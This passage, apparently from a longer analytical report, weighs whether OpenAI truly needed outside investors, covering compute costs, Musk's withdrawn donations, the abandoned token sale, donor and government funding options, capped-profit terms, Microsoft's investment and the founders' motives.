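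These sums pay for much more than research. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, of which about $19 billion went to research and development (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). A charity that sold nothing would not need the computers that answer questions from hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Cash burn is the amount by which its total spending exceeds the money its business brings in, so it can't be compared directly with the $50 billion for compute, part of which customers pay for.

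Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, stayed at the frontier with a cloud bill that was, according to Epoch AI, a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI therefore spent more than the minimum needed to stay there, but that minimum was still enormous. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on training models at $4.1 billion in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Premise 2 is true of the frontier today, even for a company that spends much less than OpenAI.

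### How much of the cost came from outside

OpenAI did not choose how much compute a language model needs to improve. If lowering a model's loss by 11% takes ten times as much compute, it takes that much whether a charity or Google trains the model. To this extent, OpenAI's leaders were right to treat the cost as a fact they had to deal with.

OpenAI had more choice about its pace. If the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by 60% every year, as it did for GPT-2, a model that costs $100 million today will cost about $10 million in two and a half years. A laboratory willing to wait that long would save about $90 million, which OpenAI would be spending to have the model early.

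Waiting does have drawbacks. Somebody has to discover the cheaper methods, and much of the saving comes from people who have already built the expensive version. If every laboratory waited, prices would presumably fall more slowly. A laboratory that is always two and a half years behind may also learn about a dangerous system only after somebody else has released it. That is a good reason to spend more to move faster if the mission requires work at the frontier, but nothing in the scaling laws requires the work to be done by a particular date.

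In 2019 the deadline came mainly from Google. OpenAI's leaders did not have to match Google's budget, but they could not control how much matching it would cost.

That is less true of the costs since 2022, as OpenAI became one of the companies that the others had to keep up with. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with starting the AI boom, which brought huge investment in computing, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though the estimates are uncertain.

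The $16 billion computing bill for 2025 is poor evidence that OpenAI had to take investors in 2019. Part of the bill exists because OpenAI used investors' money to build a popular product, which gave its rivals a reason to spend more.

It is hard to say how much of the increase OpenAI caused. Google had the money, the chips and DeepMind, and the scaling laws would have held no matter who found them. Frontier costs would probably have reached billions a year without OpenAI, but perhaps several years later, when a given level of ability would also have been much cheaper. OpenAI can no longer undo its share of the increase by spending less, because it used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and its rivals now have their own customers and investors.

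## Whether donors or governments could have paid

OpenAI's leaders turned to investors well before their bills reached billions of dollars a year, the amount that donors will not give according to the necessity argument's third premise. The charity spent $51.5 million in 2018 and would have needed about $130 million in 2019 if its cloud bill had kept growing at the same rate. Whether anyone would have given that much depends partly on how much money rich people, foundations and governments had for such work, and partly on how seriously OpenAI asked them.

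### How OpenAI lost its largest donor

Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter from 2016 and also paid its office rent from September of that year. The rent came to $12.7 million over four years, according to the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The other $25 million or so of his $38 million equals about five quarterly payments. A year of these payments, $20 million, would have covered 70% of OpenAI's spending in 2017.

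The founders began to discuss a for-profit company before this money stopped. On July 13, 2017, Brockman sent Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, an account of a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right at first but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk also said he would go to Sun Valley, where technology and media executives gather every summer, and ask someone there to donate. Eight days later Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and a "government project" at some unknown date. OpenAI published this proposal in 2024.

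The talks broke down over control. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared he would end up with absolute power over AGI. On September 20, Musk told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that they would like to continue with it.

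Musk did not resume his funding after their assurances. In early October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis explained that the commitment Musk wanted was two more board seats for himself and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time and not to poach staff if they did. They never agreed, because they doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money and knew that Musk could start a competitor whatever they signed.

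Musk testified that he stopped giving because he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman told the jury that Musk cut off the money after he did not get his way (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that Musk withheld it in the middle of the talks. The timing matters a little because it suggests his motive. A donor who stops paying halfway through a negotiation is probably trying to get better terms, while one who stops afterwards may not want to fund somebody else's start-up. Musk's email fits the second motive, but his October request for board seats fits the first.

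On either account, the talks about a company came before the halt in funding. Musk was still giving money when they began, and donations to OpenAI more than doubled that year, so a shortage of donations can't have prompted the talks. The plan for a company partly caused the shortage at the end of 2017. The founders' explanation, that they expected much larger computing bills later, fits this order of events better than the idea that OpenAI had already run out of money.

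According to OpenAI's 2024 post, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". The post doesn't give the amount. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent.

### The attempt to raise $100 million

In November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk ways to increase donations to OpenAI. Brockman noted that they had told Musk they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million for 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to *The Verge*'s trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Altman testified that OpenAI had been "running the org on a shoestring" after Musk stopped donating.

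The major donors included the foundations of Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Gabe Newell, whose company makes Dota 2, also gave money, as did Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm that later collapsed along with the exchange FTX.

Altman's $50 million is evidently the $49.9 million of contributions on the 2018 tax return. That figure includes $20 million that a donor had promised in 2017 and some of Musk's rent, so Altman and Brockman raised less than $30 million of new money in 2018. But the $20 million may have come from the same fundraising effort. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraise, which would be consistent with a large promise made a few weeks earlier.

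OpenAI raised only half of its goal, but that was still quite good for an organization that had just lost its main backer. Musk had complained in November that he was providing 70% of the cash, when he had expected to be one donor among several. If his rent payments came to $3 million or $4 million in 2018, everyone else gave about $46 million that year. Even without the $20 million promise, that was more than the roughly $19 million they had given in the previous two years together.

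They did so even though Musk's departure made fundraising harder. Altman recalled that people had questions about OpenAI's funding and wondered whether Musk "would take a vengeance on us or something" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

OpenAI's first offering of shares raised a little over $100 million, only about twice what donors had given in 2018. Altman testified that this, too, was far less than OpenAI wanted. The large increase in funding came from a single company, Microsoft, which had its own reasons to want a strong AI laboratory as a partner.

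It is hard to know how wholehearted the search for donations was. On November 6, 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He ranked a company with suitable control first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting third. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit". OpenAI says Musk knew which option they preferred. People can work honestly for their second choice, but they are likely to give up on it sooner than on their first.

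OpenAI's leaders were planning a for-profit company again less than three months into 2018, the year in which they hoped to raise $100 million in gifts. *OpenAI email archives* includes a March 25 email in which Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. An email from a month later shows that Altman wanted to complete a first round within four to six weeks. After Musk's money stopped, OpenAI never went a full year with a nonprofit as its only plan.

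### The token sale

Between the donation drive and the capped investment, OpenAI's leaders considered an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens to the public, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. Zilis called the structure an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have paid for a claim on future computing power instead of a share in a company.

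The sum was very optimistic, even during the cryptocurrency boom. The largest ICO, for a project called EOS, raised about $4 billion over the year to June 2018. Altman told Musk on January 21 that members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale because he thought it would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone involved. Brockman replied that his thinking had moved the same way. By March they had dropped the idea.

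In planning the ICO, they looked beyond gifts and ordinary shares. But the sale would hardly have kept OpenAI free of commerce, since most people who bought tokens in 2018 hoped to resell them at a profit, and OpenAI says the sale would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. The plan also shows how early they had given up on donations as a long-term answer, since the new effort to raise them was about ten weeks old when Musk agreed to the ICO in mid-January.

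### Why larger gifts did not come

There is little evidence that donors refused to give. In November 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he had "worked hard on gates", presumably Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office". Moskovitz had donated but had not visited either, and several of the people OpenAI listed on its website as backers had given nothing. But those who didn't visit had not necessarily turned down a request for money, and Musk was trying to persuade Brockman and Sutskever that fundraising was hopeless.

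It came out at the trial that Brockman had written early on to Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, to ask for a donation. He told her that he was personally giving $100,000, but he did not end up doing so.

It seems more likely that OpenAI never asked for very large gifts. The published emails, Brockman's notes and the reported testimony contain no record of a proposal to raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, a list of people to approach or a donor who declined. The closest OpenAI came to such a proposal was the $100 million goal.

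OpenAI's founders disagreed about how much a donation campaign could raise. On September 22, 2017, Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed donors would give hundreds of millions "if there is a definitive effort". Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. A month earlier, when the plan was to form a company, Brockman and Sutskever had wanted to raise much more than $100 million from the start, because the data center alone would cost that much. Zilis thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. Brockman and Sutskever were thus willing to ask investors for up to ten times the goal they later set for donors.

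The silence in the emails is not conclusive, because lawyers chose which ones to file, OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and rich donors often discuss gifts in person. OpenAI's modest fundraising goal was also reasonable, since Brockman thought more money would not speed up its work at that point. If OpenAI did not yet need hundreds of millions of dollars, its failure to raise them in 2018 is weak evidence about whether donors would have paid once it needed the money.

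At least one donor may have held back because OpenAI was planning a for-profit company. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of Moskovitz's fortune and in 2017 had granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Altman told Zilis that September that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

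This is the best evidence against premise 3 as it applies to OpenAI's next few bills. Musk was also withholding $20 million a year, saying he would do so until the founders committed to the nonprofit. The possible gift from Karnofsky's organization and a year of Musk's payments would have come to $120 million, more than twice what OpenAI raised in 2018. Musk's money came with demands for power that the others had good reason to reject, but nobody has reported a similar condition on the gift from Karnofsky's organization.

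Most other donors may not have known about OpenAI's commercial plans. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". If Scott's suspicion was right, the plans can't be why donors gave less than OpenAI hoped, though they might have become a problem later, when donors found out.

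### What rich donors were paying for

Philanthropists gave very large sums to research at about this time.

| Donor and purpose | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, to OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| Paul Allen, to the Allen Institute for AI | 2018 | $125 million over three years |
| Stephen Schwarzman, for a college of computing at MIT | 2018 | $350 million |
| Stewart and Lynda Resnick, for climate research at Caltech | 2019 | $750 million |
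| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, for research on disease | 2016 | $3 billion over ten years |
| Gates Foundation, for all its grants | 2018 | About $5 billion in the year |

Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, is the closest comparison because he funded a nonprofit AI laboratory. His gift averaged about $42 million a year, close to what OpenAI received in 2018. Schwarzman's gift was also for computing, but it paid for a permanent part of a famous university, with buildings and professorships.

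OpenAI's bills for 2019 to 2021 would have come to about $490 million if its cloud bill had doubled every year and its other costs had stayed the same. One gift the size of the Resnicks' would have covered that. But if the cloud bill had kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the total would have been about $2 billion, two-thirds of what Zuckerberg and Chan promised for a decade.

Donors also tend to make large gifts only rarely. OpenAI needed more and more money, so after 2021 it would have had to find another large donor every year, and later several a year.

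At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised the question of philanthropy by asking Altman, "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" The comparison is weak because Stanford has well over a century of graduates to ask and a large staff to ask them, while OpenAI had no graduates and apparently no fundraisers. Even with these advantages, Stanford raised only about $1.1 billion in 2018.

Altman's answer was weak as well. He pointed to the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company and said, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit" through philanthropy. The foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Altman is surely right that he could not have raised $200 billion in donations, but the charity did not need that much to pay for its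 research in 2019. The stake is valuable because the company succeeded, so its value is not evidence of whether donors could have paid for the computers.

### Free computing and loans

A cloud company could also have given OpenAI computing instead of cash, as Microsoft more or less did in 2016. Microsoft first offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, spread over three years, if OpenAI would "evangelize" for its cloud. Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within four days Microsoft had dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time, while keeping the $50 million discount.

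At list prices the discount was worth about $17 million a year, twice OpenAI's cloud bill for 2017 and more than half of its bill for 2018. OpenAI could therefore get a substantial part of its computing as a favor for its first few years. It did not rely on Microsoft for long. By December 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so OpenAI was buying at least some of its computing from Google, the rival it had been founded to beat.

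Gifts of computing work best when the computers would otherwise stand idle. A laboratory that needs thousands of chips for months at a time is competing with paying customers. It also can't safely start a long training run on machines that the owner may take back, and Musk noted that Microsoft could turn OpenAI off whenever it liked. A company that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing every year will want something in exchange. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, wrote that Microsoft and the other backers wanted a return and were unwilling to donate billions. He gave no evidence, but it would be surprising if a public company had been willing to donate that much without a return.

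Loans would not have solved the problem. OpenAI had no product revenue to repay them with, and its net assets were only $2.2 million. Interest on a $1 billion loan at 5% would have been $50 million a year, as much as all the donations OpenAI received in 2018. DeepMind had about $1 billion of debt by then, but it owed most of that to Google's parent company, which also owned DeepMind and could forgive the debt. A rich backer could have guaranteed a loan to OpenAI, but that would have amounted to promising a donation.

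### Governments

Governments could afford the research. The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, pay its annual budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs, or somewhat more than $1 billion. They spent more than 4 billion francs to build its largest particle accelerator. Sutskever compared AI to particle physics in 2017, and physicists had persuaded governments to pay for their machines.

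The American government was also buying thousands of AI chips. In 2018 the Department of Energy opened Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with more than 27,000 GPUs. Sutskever had asked for 5,000 the year before. Summit and a sister machine together cost $325 million. The department gives researchers free time on such computers if they publish their results. But it divides the time among many projects, and OpenAI wanted a machine it could control.

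Some evidence suggests that Altman asked for government money. According to a *New Yorker* report summarized in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), he told American officials in 2017, as part of a push for OpenAI funding, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no sign of the Chinese project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch".

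If the report is accurate, OpenAI's leaders approached the government and were turned down. But the officials' doubts about a secret Chinese program don't necessarily mean that they rejected public funding for AI research. No published email or filing includes an application to a science agency, a proposed budget or a formal refusal. In Brockman's 2017 plan, a "government project" came third, after the company, with two question marks in place of a date.

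Being a nonprofit gave OpenAI one advantage in asking governments for money. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that governments often mistrusted the advice of large technology companies, and that a nonprofit could offer them something more neutral. The time governments take was a serious obstacle. CERN first switched on its largest accelerator in 2008, 14 years after its members approved it. Congress can move faster than that, but OpenAI's leaders thought in 2017 that AGI might arrive within ten years.

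Public money would have brought a different kind of control, too. When Altman first suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015, he wanted the technology to "belong to the world", and a government that paid billions for it might not have agreed to that. This is a reason to prefer another source of money, but it would not have made public funding impossible.

### What public and charitable money later built

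Since 2019, several groups have trained language models without relying on a company's profits. Their models give some idea of what other funding has been able to support.

BLOOM came first, in July 2022. Hugging Face, a company, organized the project, more than 1,000 researchers worked on it, and France gave it time on a public supercomputer through a grant worth roughly €3 million. The Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen founded and funded, makes the OLMo models and publishes their training data and code. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. The program behind it had more than 20 million francs in funding and over 10 million chip-hours, which would cost about $20 million at $2 per chip-hour.

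The rule of thumb for training costs allows a rough comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI trained that model in 2022, and outside estimates put the training at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2% |
| OLMo 2, largest version | March 2025 | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6% |
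| Apertus, larger version | September 2025 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 30% |

Public and charitable money paid for capable models, but each was a few years behind the leaders. BLOOM used slightly more computing than GPT-3 and appeared two years later. The Allen Institute reported that the largest OLMo 2 model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, on a set of standard tests. Apertus used about twenty times as much computing as GPT-3, but less than a third as much as a model OpenAI had finished training three years earlier.

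These budgets understate what the models needed. Other employers paid many of BLOOM's researchers, and all three projects could build on methods that companies had already paid to discover. The Allen Institute has since attracted larger sums. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to its open models, half of it from Nvidia.

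The three models are poor evidence of the most that governments or donors would pay. Their makers mostly wanted to give researchers an open model to study, and Switzerland was not trying to beat OpenAI. Governments may also have seen less need for a public laboratory at the frontier once companies were spending billions. Still, nobody has yet built a frontier model on gifts or grants, even though governments knew by 2025 how valuable one was.

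### The answer at each scale

Donors could pay tens of millions of dollars a year. They covered OpenAI's costs through 2018, even after Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts and though OpenAI had no fundraising department. If OpenAI had been content to spend $50 million a year, the cost of computing would not have forced it to take investors.

Nobody knows whether donors would have paid hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because OpenAI did not make a serious attempt to find out. The possible $100 million gift that Altman associated with Karnofsky, added to what donors gave in 2019 anyway, would just about have covered that year's projected costs of $130 million. Philanthropists made gifts large enough to pay for two or three more years. But OpenAI had just reached only half of a $100 million goal, the possible gift was never a firm offer, and many donors would have hesitated to fund a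 laboratory that needed twice as much every year. It seems reasonable to think that donors could have funded OpenAI into 2020, and perhaps 2021 if its costs had only doubled each year. The evidence does not show that they had already refused.

Premise 3 is very probably true if the computing cost billions of dollars a year. The Gates Foundation was one of the few charities that spent this much, and OpenAI would have needed a large part of its budget, which was already paying for vaccines and other work in poor countries. By 2025, OpenAI's computing bill was about $16 billion, more than three times what the Gates Foundation had given away in 2018 and more than ten times CERN's yearly budget. Only governments could have paid that without expecting a profit. NASA's budget is about $25 billion a year, so a willing country could have afforded it, but in 2019 none had offered to pay.

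## Whether needing capital meant giving investors a claim on profits

The fourth premise of the necessity argument is that private investors will provide billions of dollars if they can earn a return. Microsoft alone has committed $13 billion since 2019, which supports the premise. But a return can be two or a hundred times the investment, and it can come with or without a say in running the company. The form objection is that needing capital explains why OpenAI made some deal with investors, but not why it agreed to these particular terms.

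Few people who hold this view object to investment as such. *Not for Private Gain* defends the company that OpenAI set up in 2019, because the nonprofit controlled it and investors' profits were capped. It objects to the later plan to remove those protections. Musk similarly testified that capped investments in a charity's subsidiary can fit the charity's mission, unless the caps are so high that profits are in effect unlimited, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

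Charities often own companies. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92% of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters. But a charity that owns a subsidiary outright owes nothing to outside shareholders, and the objection to the form OpenAI chose is about what it promised to outsiders.

### What the first investors received

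OpenAI LP negotiated a cap on returns with each investor. In the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated. OpenAI Nonprofit would get anything above the cap. If that $10 million stake returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion, but if it returned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

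The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

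A need for money can't explain these limits, since each of them made the company less attractive to investors. For the sake of the mission, OpenAI's leaders evidently gave up some of their ability to raise money, which counts against the idea that they only wanted to get rich.

The size of the cap is more doubtful. TechCrunch suggested that 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. A simple calculation shows what that would have asked of investors. Suppose an investor expects to receive either the full cap or nothing. The investment breaks even, on average, when

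chance of success = 1 ÷ cap

If the investment otherwise returns nothing, an investor needs a 1% chance of reaching a cap of 100 times the investment to break even on average, a 5% chance with a cap of 20, and a 10% chance with a cap of 10. An investor who expects to wait ten years, and could earn 10% a year elsewhere, needs about 2.6 times those chances, or 26% for the lowest cap. Few people in 2019 would have given OpenAI a one-in-four chance of building something that valuable. In practice, OpenAI could also have become a fairly successful company without building AGI, which makes a low cap easier to accept.

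The first round suggests that OpenAI had little room to offer investors less. In March 2018, Altman planned to cap returns at 50 times the investment, but the cap had doubled by the time he announced the company a year later. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, testified that he learned in late 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, GeekWire reported. It raised a little over $100 million, about a fifth of that target, even though investors could earn up to a hundredfold return. A tenfold cap would probably have attracted less.

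Some investors may have needed less persuasion, though. The first investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, according to Fortune (2019). Hoffman had already given OpenAI money with no prospect of a return, so his foundation might well have accepted a much lower cap on its returns.

OpenAI expected to offer lower caps as it made progress, and it apparently did. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. Investors could therefore accept far less than a hundredfold return once OpenAI had results to show. The lower cap was still going to rise, however. GeekWire reported that a footnote allowed for an increase of 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in four years.

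### What Microsoft paid for

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion. GeekWire found in the court exhibits that Microsoft received in return a capped share of the profits, exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology.

Much of the money would go back to Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), Brockman called it a "cash investment", but Altman said that most of it would pay for computing, and the contract would eventually make Microsoft the only supplier. Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the arrangements, described much of the value of the earlier investment as computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, but the difference matters less than it seems because cash that OpenAI had to spend at Microsoft was not very different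 from a large supply of computing.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that July that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, presumably by market value. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling it computing than from its share of OpenAI's profits.

Microsoft had other reasons to pay. In a June 2019 memo, Scott and Hood told Microsoft's board that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. Scott wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft needed to build. He wrote that without OpenAI, Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to develop its own program quickly. Bill Gates disagreed and wanted the company to do the work itself.

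None of these benefits depended on a share of OpenAI's profits. A charity can sell a license, as universities do with their patents, and it can promise to buy all its computing from one supplier. OpenAI Nonprofit could have offered Microsoft both in exchange for $1 billion, paid in advance as cash and computing. The charity would have had no shareholders and would have kept anything it earned later.

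This is the most specific alternative that supporters of the form objection can cite, but there is no sign that OpenAI proposed it. Its leaders did intend to earn money from licenses. Fortune reported in 2019 that OpenAI could choose which technologies to license to Microsoft, and that the licenses were meant to fund its work on AGI.

Microsoft might have agreed, even though it had earlier refused to supply OpenAI cheaply. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for the Dota project. That August Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, concluded that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. By early 2018 Scott was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". But in those talks OpenAI was mainly offering publicity for Azure. A license to technology that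 might help Microsoft catch up with Google was worth more, especially after Scott had looked closely at how far behind Microsoft was.

Microsoft would still have been unlikely to pay $1 billion up front for a license alone. OpenAI had no product, so nobody could say what the license was worth. Buyers in that position usually pay a small sum at first and royalties if the technology sells, which would have left OpenAI short of money until it had something to sell. Shares suit this uncertainty better because the investor pays now and gains in proportion to the work's success. A deal combining a smaller payment, donated computing and later royalties seems possible, but it would probably have raised less.

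OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed in 2019 through loans or sales to ordinary customers. Its first commercial product was access to GPT-3, which it trained on a supercomputer that it and Microsoft built after Microsoft invested.

A license deal would have avoided shareholders, but it would also have been commercial, and Microsoft would still have had privileged use of technology that OpenAI had said it would develop for everyone. In 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3 anyway. The possibility of raising capital without giving investors a claim on profits is therefore a better argument against the need for the profit share than against the need to commercialize.

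The investment also gave Microsoft a say in how OpenAI could change. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that required investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. Investors voted according to how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions. (At one point its share reached 98%, a Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, testified. He said the company had never refused a request.)

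Three months before that memo, OpenAI had promised to merge with another organization that shared its values if that would avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. On paper, Microsoft could now have stopped such a merger. Investors commonly ask for a veto over decisions that could wipe out their stake, so the need for capital explains why OpenAI granted some protection. OpenAI had much less bargaining power because one company was supplying nearly all the money.

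### Hiring, money and control

OpenAI's leaders wanted a company partly for reasons unrelated to the price of chips. In May 2015, when Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk, he suggested that a nonprofit should hold the technology for the world while the staff received "startup-like compensation if it works". That November, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Both emails came more than a year before the founders decided that computing would be the main expense.

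The March 2019 announcement gave hiring, as well as computing, as a reason OpenAI needed capital. Hiring was already a problem in January 2018, when Brockman told Musk in an email that OpenAI published in 2024, "We lose people on comp [compensation] currently, but pretty much only on comp". He wanted 900 staff by the end of 2020.

Hiring and computing were partly the same problem, since OpenAI could pay researchers in shares and save its cash for computers. But even if computing had been free, OpenAI would have had trouble competing for staff on salary alone. Hiring was therefore a second reason to set up a company, and it arose more from what Google paid researchers than from how many chips the researchers used. The need to hire doesn't explain why outside investors should get a hundredfold return, because OpenAI could have given its staff shares without selling any to outsiders.

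The least flattering evidence of motive is in Brockman's journal. In September 2017 he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". The judge quoted the entry in her January 2026 order, and Fortune (2026) called the notes the single most damaging piece of evidence.

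At the trial, Brockman said the question was "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*. The Information noted that he was weighing several paths for OpenAI when he wrote it. But Newsday (2026) reported that he had invested no money of his own, and he received a large stake when the company began in 2019. Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into OpenAI after Musk left, and that his finances still came second to its mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

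His explanation is plausible, since people write things in a journal that they never act on. The email he and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman on September 20, 2017 is better evidence, because they wrote it to the people they were negotiating with, before anyone had sued. They admitted that "the idea of financial return" within two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not challenged Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They regretted this, and in the same email offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire.

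Altman, by contrast, told Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI, so a founder's stake can't explain why he favored the capped-profit company.

The founders spent more of 2017 arguing about control than about caps or computing bills. CTV News reported that Altman testified Musk first asked for 90% of the equity and later demanded a majority. In September, Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, described him as fairly fixed on 50% to 60%. Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four of the first seven directors, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his share of the votes to fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16.

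Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. By November, Brockman was writing in his notes that "the true answer is that we want him out".

This quarrel explains some of what OpenAI did in 2019 better than the cost of computing does. Its leaders might have wanted a company without Musk even if they had needed no money. They had just refused to let him own most of the company, so it is not surprising that they put the nonprofit's board in charge. Raising money elsewhere also meant they no longer depended on Musk, who had stopped donating and would not resume until they accepted his conditions.

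The leaders' financial motives don't prove that OpenAI didn't need capital. Its tax returns show that its cloud bill grew about thirteenfold from 2016 to 2018, which is evidence of the need that doesn't depend on what Brockman hoped to earn. But the motives make the leaders less reliable judges of whether OpenAI had an alternative, because the option they chose gave several of them a chance at great wealth. The motives can also help explain details that the bills can't, such as who received shares and how many.

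### How investment created a need for revenue

OpenAI's leaders had hoped to put off earning a return until they had built safe AGI, but within fifteen months they were selling access to GPT-3 because they needed to raise more capital.

The pressure grew with each investment. In February 2021, while negotiating for up to $2 billion more, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders saw the target as necessary to justify their next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response.

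The revenue target was only 1% of the investment it was supposed to secure. OpenAI wanted the sales mainly as evidence for Microsoft, not to pay for computers. A donor might have asked for published research or safety work, but Microsoft wanted to see that the technology would sell.

After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI also needed computing capacity to serve its users. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity", and Nadella replied that it was best to start charging sooner. In May 2025 Altman told staff in writing that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. OpenAI would not have had those users if it had stayed a research laboratory, and each round of investment helped it build products that required further investment.

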